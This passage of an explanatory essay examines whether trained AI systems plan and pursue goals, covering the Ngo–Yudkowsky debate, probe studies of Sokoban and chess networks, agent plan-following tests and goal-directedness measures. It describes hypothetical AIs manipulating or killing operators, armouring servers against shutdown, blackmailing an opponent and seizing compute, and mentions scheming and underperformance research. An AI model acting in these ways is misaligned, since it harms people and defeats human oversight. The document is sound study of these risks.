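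Ngo hoped that developers could build a planner that spent 99% of its time on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system that designed tiny machines and spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators would be lethal. He said a safe system would have to spend too little time on the idea to finish the thought.

### Why tools might lose to agents

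A tool AI, such as Karnofsky's route planner, gives people information and leaves them to act, while an agent AI acts by itself. Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will outcompete tools, partly because people are slow. If a project involves 200 decisions and a manager takes 15 minutes to approve each one, the approvals alone take 50 hours. A competitor whose system makes the decisions itself could be finished by then.

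He also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools. A tool learns from whatever data people give it, while an agent can choose which experiment to run next, which examples to study and which calculations to spend more time on. If it chooses well, it learns more from the same resources. So even a developer who only wants good answers has a reason to build a system that takes actions to find them.

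Both arguments are about what people will build, so they leave open whether a tool could do the same work more slowly. They are most persuasive where speed matters and mistakes do little harm, but a hospital may well prefer to wait for a doctor's approval. Drexler's architecture is also less vulnerable to these arguments than a pure tool, because it includes systems that act and reserves only the larger decisions for people. Competition is a bigger problem for MONA, because in the programming experiment, a company that compared the two models by their measured scores would have bought the one that wrote worse code.

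An agent in Branwen's sense, like a self-driving car, doesn't need a standing goal. Competition would favour longer assignments and less supervision, which would give an assigned goal more time to cause trouble. But competition gives developers much less reason to want a system that pursues goals nobody assigned.

### Ngo's substitution test

In the comments on Raemon's dialogue, Ngo proposed a test for the argument about plans. He took the sentence about curing cancer and replaced the cure with other tasks:

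- winning a chess game against a grandmaster
- writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's
- solving the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics
- founding a billion-dollar company
- curing cancer
- founding a ten-trillion-dollar company
- taking over the United States
- solving the alignment problem, that is, making AI systems reliably do what people intend
- taking over the galaxy

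The argument has the same structure for every task, but it clearly fails for chess, since chess programs have beaten grandmasters without seizing power. Ngo thought it very likely failed for the poem and guessed that it failed for the Riemann hypothesis. He was willing to concede that it held for taking over the galaxy. He then asked why training a system to cure cancer would produce a misaligned agent when training one to play chess doesn't. People need a lot of agency to cure a disease, but he had told Yudkowsky that evolution didn't shape people for abstract thinking. Machines easily beat people at chess, and perhaps machines less agentic than people could beat them at medical research too.

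One commenter answered that safety depends on how difficult a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. The Riemann hypothesis is difficult but isolated, so a safe system could probably solve it. Starting a billion-dollar company is difficult and requires constant interaction with the real world. Ngo agreed that this made sense, but asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. Another commenter suggested that running a company that has to sell a product against established competitors is already dangerous, because a system that can outwit competitors is close to realising that it could outwit people in general. That is a reason to worry about companies, but it doesn't establish where the danger begins.

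Others argued that even playing chess is unsafe if the system is powerful enough. It might gather computing power to check its moves, armour its servers against anyone who wanted to switch them off, or drug the grandmaster. One imagined an oracle that advises its user to ask the grandmaster about his recent trip to Madrid, so that the grandmaster realises somebody knows about his affair and loses on purpose. Ngo replied that everyone agrees an arbitrarily powerful optimiser is dangerous, but he was asking about the first system able to do each task. If that system isn't very agentic, people could use it before anyone builds a more dangerous one.

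Ngo compared this to watching evolution and asking whether the first animals to take over the world would already have solved the Riemann hypothesis. Humans had not, because their intelligence is better suited to building civilisations than to mathematics. Ngo hoped that AI systems would have the opposite strengths and be much better at science than at taking over. One commenter objected that people may have taken over first because they cared more about it. A fair comparison, they said, would need a history in which humanity's main goal was to solve the Riemann hypothesis.

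### The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, has since carried out the third task on Ngo's list. On 20 November 2026 he announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's language model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the numbers at which the Riemann zeta function equals zero. Knowing where these numbers lie helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur.

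Writers on AI risk had used this problem as an example for years. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, recalls a scenario from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* in which an AI agent asked to prove the hypothesis converts the solar system into computing hardware to get as much computing power as possible. Like Russell's coffee robot, Bostrom's agent could harm people without disliking them, because it pursues its goal by any means.

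Alpöge and Claude divided the work quite differently. In his account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge set out to combine two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the full problem. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. For one step, Claude suggested using a chain of √*X* transformations for a sum of length *X*, so a sum of length 1,000,000 would need 1,000. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians. He has also said that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics involved. His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) credits "judicious and patient prompting" of an unreleased model.

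The proof was about 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to read. Alpöge released it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes four checks at the University of Waterloo, including one with a second, independently written checking program. None found an error. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

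Ngo's guess about this task was therefore right. People obtained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis from an AI system, and nothing like Bostrom's scenario happened. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that some months earlier, a staff member had asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the hypothesis. It failed, but it improved a known result about how many of the zeta function's zeros satisfy the hypothesis. Bostrom's machine would have responded to failure by looking for more hardware, whereas this attempt ended there, and a later one began because a person took up the problem again. That fits a system working on assigned tasks, although it is weak evidence about what Claude would do with far more freedom to act.

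We can infer less from the proof about the other tasks on the list, because Lean removes the difficulty that Raemon and Wentworth worried about. Lean checks the proof, so a mathematician can know that the theorem is true without understanding 17 million lines or trusting whatever produced them. A plan to cure cancer might be just as hard to read, but no program can check that following it would leave people unharmed.

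The proof is consistent with Yudkowsky's concession in 2021 that a superhuman theorem prover might not be much of an agent. He expected such a prover to need some outer procedure to direct its search, since human mathematicians constantly work toward goals, proving smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. Yet the proof alarmed him. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, he calls the hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He compares the news to a private company announcing that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is below weapons grade but might come from a process that can enrich it further.

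He is alarmed more by the methods that produced the system than by any goals it may have. He expects those methods to make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively, including making better AI. That would be dangerous even if the system that proved the theorem had no aims of its own. Williams considers the opposite possibility, that skill at mathematics doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields. A system could then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

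In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, Snider (2026) agrees that AI research may now speed up, but doesn't think the proof should make people expect disaster. AI systems could do superhuman research before they could act independently across most of the real world, which he considers lucky for safety. Ngo had hoped for this order, which is the reverse of how humans developed. But Snider calls it a coincidence, because AI companies are also training their systems to act independently. They already want systems that can do the next task on Ngo's list, founding a company, where customers and competitors react to every move.

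## Do trained neural networks plan when nobody programmed them to?

Yudkowsky expects that training a system on difficult tasks will tend to make it plan. One way to test this is to train a neural network on a task without building in any procedure for looking ahead, then check whether it has learned to plan.

### Reading a plan and changing it

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called its internal activity, and turns those into an action. To look for a plan in this activity, researchers train a much simpler program, called a probe, to predict something from it, such as where the network will move five steps from now. For each possible answer, a linear probe multiplies every number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. It then picks the answer with the highest score.

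A probe might compute the future move from information about the present, even if the network has not. Researchers guard against this by keeping the probe small and by training another probe on the raw input, or on a network with random settings. If the probe on the trained network does much better, training has probably put the information there.

Even then, the network might not use the information. So researchers also intervene by changing the activity that the probe reads and watching whether the behaviour changes to match. If the parcel robot stored a note to take the key next, an experimenter could overwrite it with a note to open the door and see which way the robot went.

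### Networks that learned to push boxes

The clearest evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets on a small walled board. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into the wrong corner can make a level impossible. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks on levels with four boxes. The networks received rewards for getting boxes onto targets and finishing levels, and a small penalty for each step. They had no built-in model of the game and no search procedure, but the best design had a memory that kept the layout of the board, and it repeated its computation three times before each move.

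After a billion steps of training, this network solved 99% of levels it had never seen. A competing system with an explicit model for simulating moves solved 84%. When the researchers made the network stand still for a few steps before it started, its success on harder levels rose by about 5%, as one would expect if it used the time to plan. Its performance also fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes.

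Guez and colleagues chose to judge planning by behaviour, and asked whether a definition should exclude a network that imitated a planner almost perfectly. If planning is defined as comparing predicted outcomes, such a network might not qualify, because an elaborate set of learned rules could produce the same results, much as the parcel robot with three instructions can look like a planner.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) later studied a network of the same design in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, in which direction the network would next push a box off it, if at all. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network held for that square, yet it predicted this far better than a probe given the board itself.

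Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and in some examples the network replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers gave the network extra time, the routes it represented predicted its later actions more accurately.

For the intervention, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally took the short route. They changed its activity to represent the squares on the short route as ones it would never use, and the start of the long route as the path to take. The network then took the long route and solved the level in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer they changed, compared with 28% to 34% after random changes of similar size. When the choice was between routes for a box, the intervention worked in 56% to 81% of attempts, compared with 4% to 32%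 for random changes.

A network can have a plan without having compared it with others, and *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) treats these as separate questions. A probe of the network's internal activity predicted the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, and changing the activity it read often changed where the boxes went. A probe for the player's own movements scored 72 out of 100 for prediction, but interventions based on it changed the network's behaviour in only 7% of cases on average.

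They also noticed that the network sometimes walked in circles before making a push it could not undo. Its represented plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times, so the walking seems to have given it time to compute. But they found no sign that the network assigned each plan a value and chose the one with the highest value, and they concluded, with low confidence, that it did not search explicitly.

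A year later, several of the same researchers described the mechanism in much more detail in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025). They found that the network stores its routes in a form people can read without a probe. Its activity consists of 96 grids of numbers, each laid out like the board. In one grid, for instance, a high number on a square means that a box there will go right. The network builds a plan as follows.

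- It marks the first few squares of possible routes next to the boxes and the targets.
- Learned connections extend each route by a square at a time, usually straight ahead and sometimes around a corner.
- A wall or other obstacle produces negative numbers, which spread back along the route and erase it.
- Where two routes would send a box in different directions, each weakens the other until the stronger one wins.

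The researchers tested this account by altering the network. Erasing what it had stored in the 59 grids that hold routes cut the share of levels it solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. When they removed the connections between competing directions on a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 board after the researchers strengthened the connections that extend routes.

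This comes close to what the parcel robot does when it plans. The network represents competing courses of action, has a partial model of where each push would move a box, and favours routes that reach a target over routes that hit a wall. Unlike the robot, it never adds up a score for a complete plan. It tends to choose short routes because they connect first, and the route activity does not represent the penalty for each step. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as a working example of a "mesa-optimizer", a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The goal they found, getting boxes onto targets, is also the network's only task, so the result supports the claim that the network plans but does not show that it has a goal that carries over from one task to another.

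The Sokoban result is also evidence that a difficult task can produce planning without human examples, but not that it always will. Researchers chose Sokoban because it seems to require planning, and the successful network's design suits the game's grid. In the 2019 experiments, a network with a simpler kind of memory solved only 74% of levels, and a network of that kind did not improve when given extra time.

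### Looking ahead in chess

Chess networks that play without search are a second test. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined a network from Leela Chess Zero on 22,500 puzzles that it could solve and a weaker network couldn't. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight, a pawn takes it, and White then moves a rook to deliver checkmate. A player who doesn't foresee the rook move has little reason to give up the knight.

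This network keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares. The researchers made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, and copied the resulting activity for one square into the network while it evaluated the original position. Doing this for the destination square of the player's second move had an unusually large effect, on average enough to reduce the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. They also found a component that carries information from that square to the square of the first move. Blocking this single link, one number out of about 1.5 million similar ones, had a comparable effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

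In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) tested whether the network compares different lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues had not done. The test used 609 puzzles with an alternative line. Disrupting the squares that mattered to one line often led the network to choose the other, which suggests that it considers both. Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves, but the evidence was weak at that distance and depended heavily on the type of position.

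The network doesn't always play the move its look-ahead finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes thousands of puzzles in which the right move ranks first in a middle layer but not after the final layers. It reports that the look-ahead still works in these positions, based on the same tests that Jenner's team used. The final layers seem to override the look-ahead with a learned preference for safe play, since most of the abandoned solutions involve a sacrifice. Changing the network's activity to weaken that preference recovered 71.7% of those solutions. In 97% of the puzzles, the network's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the right move than after the move it played.

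Leela is weaker evidence than Sokoban that tasks by themselves lead networks to plan, because Leela learned from the results of an earlier program's tree search. It is better evidence about amortised policies, since it suggests that a network trained to copy a planner's answers can also learn to do some of the planning.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-known example in a language model comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line that ended with "grab it" and had it write the second. Activity associated with "rabbit" and "habit" appeared before Claude had written any of the second line, rather than only when it reached the rhyme, and the line then ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the activity for "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit".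 When they added activity for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", even though that doesn't rhyme.

So Claude had chosen an ending and fitted the words before it to match. This is good evidence of planning over the length of a line, with at least two candidate endings available at the start, but it is far from evidence of planning a project. Taufeeque and colleagues also point out that explanations of this kind apply only to the prompts the researchers examined, whereas their own account of the Sokoban network is based on its connections and applies to any level.

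In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for plans in a language model that had to act. They gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text picture of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. Its moves were optimal 97% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 79% of the time on 15-by-15 grids.

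Probes recovered an approximate map of the grid from the model's activity. Even on the largest grids, the estimated positions of the agent and the goal were less than two squares off on average. On average, 58% of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on this map.

Another probe was meant to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. Using activity from after the model had written out its reasoning, it got the first move right in 66% of cases. It predicted longer sequences best from activity before the reasoning, but even then it got all of the first five moves right in only 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because a route toward the bottom right consists mostly of moves down and to the right, so a probe that detected only the general direction would beat it.

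The interventions were less successful than in Sokoban. Arghal and colleagues copied in activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal had moved. Changing one layer at the points where their probes had decoded the map didn't affect the model's choices. The choices changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer, either where the model read the grid or just before it gave its move. Replacing everything the model has computed from the grid is similar to showing it another grid. The model may therefore contain the map and the partial plan without their determining its next step.

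### Plans that a computer can check

Finding a plan inside a network doesn't show that the plan is any good. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) pairs 50 problems in ordinary English with precise versions in a formal planning language. The problems include stacking blocks, delivering parcels and assigning patients to hospital beds. The formal versions let a program check whether every action was possible when the model took it and whether the plan reached its goal.

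The four models tested were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. When a model had to submit its whole plan in advance, GPT-4o did best, solving 31 of the 40 solvable problems (77.5%) with a prompt that made it reason step by step first. When the models acted one step at a time, GPT-4o again did best but solved only 16 of the 40.

The models found acting step by step harder than planning in advance, although it should not have been. They could have looked up the full description of the problem, made a complete plan and then carried it out, and the researchers prove that an agent doing this would score at least as well as one that planned in advance. But the models looked at the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although their instructions advised them to do so when unsure. Most failed runs ended when the model attempted an impossible action.

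Ten of the problems had no solution. Some, for example, required a tower whose blocks rested on one another in a circle. The models recognised that a problem was unsolvable in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%), and usually produced a plan anyway. A program that searched every reachable state would find that none was the goal, so this result counts against the idea that these models search systematically.

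The researchers also tried Tree of Thoughts, a prompting method that comes close to the definition of planning. The model proposes several continuations, scores them, and keeps the best. Compared with asking directly, this method used about 22 times as much text, and three of the four models did worse. If a model is bad at predicting which steps are possible, it won't necessarily do better by comparing more of its own predictions.

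The test was strict in that a single impossible action ended the run, whereas an office robot that pushes a locked door can usually go back for the key. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues accept that a more forgiving rule would favour models that act step by step. The choice of models is a more important limitation. All four are old by the standards of late 2026, and the researchers deliberately left out models trained to reason at length because the prompting methods were designed for models without that training. The results are strong evidence that a language model can be fluent without being able to plan reliably, but they provide little evidence about the strongest systems now in use.

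### Plans that agents announce and then drop

Many AI agents write a plan before they begin a task. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents follow these plans. They used Qwen3.6-35B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-26B on household tasks in a text-based simulator, two sets of web tasks, and repairs to real software. The agent's plan was added to its instructions, but nothing forced the agent to follow it. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the steps in order, allowing for extra actions in between.

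On the household tasks, the software repairs and one set of web tasks, the agents kept to the order of their plan in 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and the task. On the other set of web tasks, they did so in 42% to 68%. They kept to longer plans much less often. In the household simulator, agents kept to plans of four or five steps in 37% to 50% of runs, but almost never to plans of more than seven steps.

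These percentages are rough. When two people judged a sample of the runs, they often disagreed with the checking program and nearly as often with each other. On a scale from 0 (the agreement expected by chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), the program's agreement with the two people was 0.31 and 0.34, and their agreement with each other was 0.35.

Dropping a plan can also be sensible, as it is for Suchman's canoeist. An agent that expects to find a mug in the kitchen should drop its plan to go there if it sees the mug on the desk. But Oota and colleagues found that writing a plan helped little. DeepSeek's success rate in the household simulator was 44% without a plan and 48% with one, while several other combinations of model and task did slightly worse with a plan.

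Success rose much more when ordinary software controlled how the agent used its plans. The best such arrangement, which the researchers call "search", raised DeepSeek's result in the household simulator to 92%. The agent carried out several plans separately, and a judge then picked the most promising result. This is closer to trial and error than to foresight, and it wouldn't work for the robot with the jammed drill, which gets only one attempt. An arrangement that split the task into smaller goals, without making several attempts, still reached 84%.

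Both studies tested what agents do with written plans. Like a probe's reading, a written plan may predict an agent's behaviour without controlling it, or may fail to predict it. An agent that ignores its written plan might still be following a different, unwritten one.

### Success on long projects

AI agents have become much better at long pieces of work. The Remote Labor Index tests them on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, *Remote Labor Index*, by Mazeika and colleagues, reported that the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

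According to Soares's argument about long projects, this is good evidence for the steering claim. It also means that we can't use GPT-4o's failures with blocks and hospital beds to judge what current agents can achieve.

It is harder to tell whether the result shows planning, because the index measures only the finished work. Suppose an agent has to build a small online shop. It can write some code, run it, read the error message, fix the fault, and repeat this a hundred times. Most of that is feedback. The agent may also have learned from many similar shops how such a project usually goes, and an amortised policy would then account for much of the rest. Planning becomes important when an early choice, such as storing orders in a way that makes refunds impossible, causes trouble that the agent discovers from feedback too late. A score of 41.3% doesn't show how many projects contain such choices,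 or how the agent made them.

A contest at the board game Risk shows how easily one can mistake other strengths for better planning. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (Ekne, 2026), four models played 32 games against one another under time limits. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 20, GPT-5.1 won 6, Claude Opus 4.7 won 4 and Kimi K2.6 won 2. Ekne then had models from the same four companies write only the plans, while one cheaper model made all the moves. Claude's plans won 10 games, Gemini's and OpenAI's 8 each, and Kimi's 6, which is about the spread chance would produce if the plans were equally good. The second contest used a newer OpenAI model, and both contests tested only Risk, but much of Gemini's original lead seems to have come from how well it carried out its turns.

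Even so, the best agents probably do some planning. Current models often write down several approaches, predict what could go wrong with each and choose one before they act. If that text determines what the agent does next, the agent is planning, whether or not anything similar happens inside the network between one word and the next. An experimenter could test this as in Sokoban, by changing the written choice to a different approach and seeing whether the agent's work changes too. If the agent continues with its original approach, the text did not determine what it did.

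### Learning from people who plan

Unlike the Sokoban networks, language models could also have learned to plan from their training text, which includes recipes, travel itineraries, project proposals and annotated chess games, all written by people who had plans. This makes it hard to interpret a language model that appears to plan. It might only be reproducing the form of a plan, or it might really plan but have learned to do so from people rather than because its tasks required it.

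If the first possibility is right, a model should do worse when a problem stops resembling familiar text. In earlier tests that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues review, language models' plans failed more often when the experimenters replaced the names of objects and actions with meaningless ones, which leaves the rules the same and would make no difference to a search program. Models trained to reason did much better, but were still unreliable on large problems with disguised names. But the two sets of problems that Miro-Lopez-Feliu's team invented were not consistently harder for the models than the three well-known sets, so memory of published problems can't explain all of the models' success.

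Arghal and colleagues may have seen a direct effect of such text. When they put a key in a grid with no door, GPT-OSS-20B picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. When a door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Its behaviour resembled a human player's in both cases, but only the second is evidence of a plan, because the key helped the model reach the goal only when there was a door.

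If a language model has really learned to plan, saying that it plans is not anthropomorphic, even if it learned this from human text. But we can't conclude from such a model that any capable system would end up planning, since a system trained differently might never see an example of planning. Developers now usually train language models with reinforcement learning on tasks as well as on human text, and we can't tell from the finished model which kind of training produced a given ability.

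The Sokoban networks avoid the problem because their training included no text and no games played by people. Bush and colleagues also note that the network they studied builds many routes in parallel, starting from the boxes and the targets at the same time, unlike the usual planning programs in reinforcement learning. Nobody had shown it that method, and most people probably wouldn't solve the puzzle that way either.

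## How can goal pursuit be tested without reading human motives into behaviour?

Researchers can look for a plan inside a small Sokoban network, but most claims about the goals of large AI systems rest on the systems' behaviour. People easily read goals into behaviour. In a classic experiment by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people who watched an animation of moving geometric shapes saw a story of pursuit, conflict and escape. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, also describe the "ELIZA effect", named after an early chatbot whose users credited it with understanding and empathy because of superficial cues in its replies.

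The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought it could be useful to predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He called this strategy the "intentional stance". In the alternative "physical stance", we predict from the laws of physics and the thing's construction. Dennett held that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares take the intentional stance when they advise predicting a chess program's moves by asking which one gives it the best chance of winning.

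One objection is that this makes goals too easy to attribute. Someone who assumes that a falling rock wants to reach the ground will correctly predict where it ends up. As Shah's relatives and their laptops show, a goal can also seem useful merely because the observer lacks a better explanation. A stricter test would require the goal to predict behaviour better than a rival description does, and to still predict it in new situations.

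### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives a way to calculate which of two rival descriptions fits a system better. A "device" description gives the system's response to each input directly, while an "agent" description specifies an outcome and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. The device description is better for a falling stone, because Newton's laws predict the stone's path exactly, whereas the idea that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why the path is a parabola.

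A thermostat is a borderline case because describing it as a device ("if it's too cold, start heating") is about as simple as describing it as an agent ("keep the temperature near the setting"). AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go well without searching, is easier to describe as an agent. "It wants to win at Go" takes one line, whereas a device description would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers.

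The calculation starts from even odds and uses Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

Here *A* is the probability of the actions the system took, averaged over the agent descriptions, and *D* is the same probability averaged over the device descriptions.

Orseau and his co-authors tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each agent description had one balloon as its goal. Each device description determined the next move from what was in front of the triangle and which way it had last moved. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured an agent by about 940 to 1. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, they favoured a device by hundreds of millions to one. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 were enough, still counted as an agent because the balloon was so hard to reach. Another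 triangle followed the walls. The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn" predicted its moves much better than any of the four goals did, although an observer might say that it wanted to avoid the walls.

In one case the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned away to the green one. The device description was more probable if agents had to keep a single goal, but the agent description was much more probable if they could occasionally switch. A system can therefore count as an agent without having a standing goal and, as AlphaGo's policy network shows, without searching. The method is best suited to testing the steering claim, and even then the result depends on which goals the observer thinks to include. If "run in circles" had been one of those goals, the circling triangle would have looked much more like an agent. Orseau and colleagues accept this and describe the probability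 as subjective.

### How much better does a goal predict?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they compare the goal with pure chance. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the improvement in prediction that comes from assuming that a system pursues a particular goal instead of acting at random. For a single decision among *n* actions, it is

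MEG = max over β of E[log *p*(*a* | *s*, β) − log(1/*n*)]

The average E is taken over the situations *s* that the system meets and the actions *a* that it takes, using natural logarithms. The prediction *p* comes from an imaginary chooser that prefers actions with a higher utility *u*:

*p*(*a* | *s*, β) = exp(β*u*(*a*, *s*)) / Σ exp(β*u*(*b*, *s*)), summed over all available actions *b*

At β = 0 this chooser acts at random, and as β grows it takes the best action more reliably. It is as random as possible while achieving a certain average utility, hence the term "maximum entropy".

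Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and sees cheese on one side. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. The mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The chooser that predicts this best also goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, which requires β = log 2, or about 0.69. The average log probability of its predictions is

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 ≈ −0.50

For random guessing the figure is log 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference gives the mouse a MEG of 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0. Scores for separate decisions add up, so after 20 choices the first mouse's total would be about 3.9, which corresponds to odds of roughly 47 to 1 in favour of the goal over chance.

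A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's position predicts its behaviour just as well. No system scores above zero for an outcome it can't affect. Easy goals also produce low scores. In a grid with a cliff along one edge, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target from one square to four and measured the best policy for each size. The score for reaching the target fell as the target grew, because reaching a target is weaker evidence of pursuing it when many routes lead there.

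The result of a test for goal pursuit depends heavily on which outcomes the observer measures. Shah's twitching robot would get the maximum score if its own twitches could count as its goal, so MacDermott and colleagues recommend measuring effects on the world instead. For the same reason, they think scoring a language model on the text it produces would tell us little.

They also prove a result that matters for claims about self-preservation. If a mouse can affect whether it gets the cheese only by going through a gate, it will score at least as high for going through the gate as for getting the cheese, so an experimenter can't tell from its behaviour in that maze which of the two it is after. The experimenter has to break the connection, for instance by moving the cheese to the near side of the gate, much as outcome devaluation separates goals from habits in rats.

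In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that any such measure can be objective. The mouse might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and its goal can always be refined further. If a second mouse is competing for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable. They conclude that a score only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. That seems right, but some models still fit better than others. For example, if someone replaces the cheese with bread, a mouse that wants any food will eat it, but a mouse that wants cheese may not.

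### Do language models use the abilities they have?

A system may fail to reach a goal because it isn't pursuing it or because it lacks the skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these by comparing a model's result with what its own abilities should allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result its abilities allow − random result)

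A model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if it does the task badly, and a model that does no better than chance scores 0.

The models worked in a simulated world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. They could measure a block as often as they liked, but the readings had a typical error of 10%. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. In another, the models knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. A harder version required them to build the two towers while some of their actions went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia interrupted them. The last task combined all of this with measuring. The researchers also tested each skill separately to work out what a model should be able to achieve. For example, if random towers average 15 centimetres and a model's skills should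 get it to 17, it scores 0.5 for reaching 16.

None of the eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to use its full abilities on the two tasks that involved measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when finding a block's height was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but went ahead without doing so. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

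The models may have learned in training to keep their output short, a possibility Everitt and colleagues mention. That would conflict with measuring each block many times, and could look like laziness. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. But the researchers tested only pursuit of the goal given in the prompt, so the score doesn't show whether a model has goals of its own. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the team left out reasoning models because these kept inventing the simulator's responses.

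### Talking apes and a hired human

In the 1970s, many researchers believed that apes were learning human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe had learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". She might have invented a name for it, or she might have signed "water" and then "bird" because she could see both. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this research with recent claims that AI systems are "scheming", meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers don't want.

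Ape researchers tended to write down the most impressive sign combinations without asking how often they would come up by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace instead recorded every session with a chimpanzee called Nim. When he analysed the videos, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs and included "eat orange me eat orange give me you". Terrace suggested that the chimps might simply produce signs for things they wanted, in no particular order, until a treat arrived.

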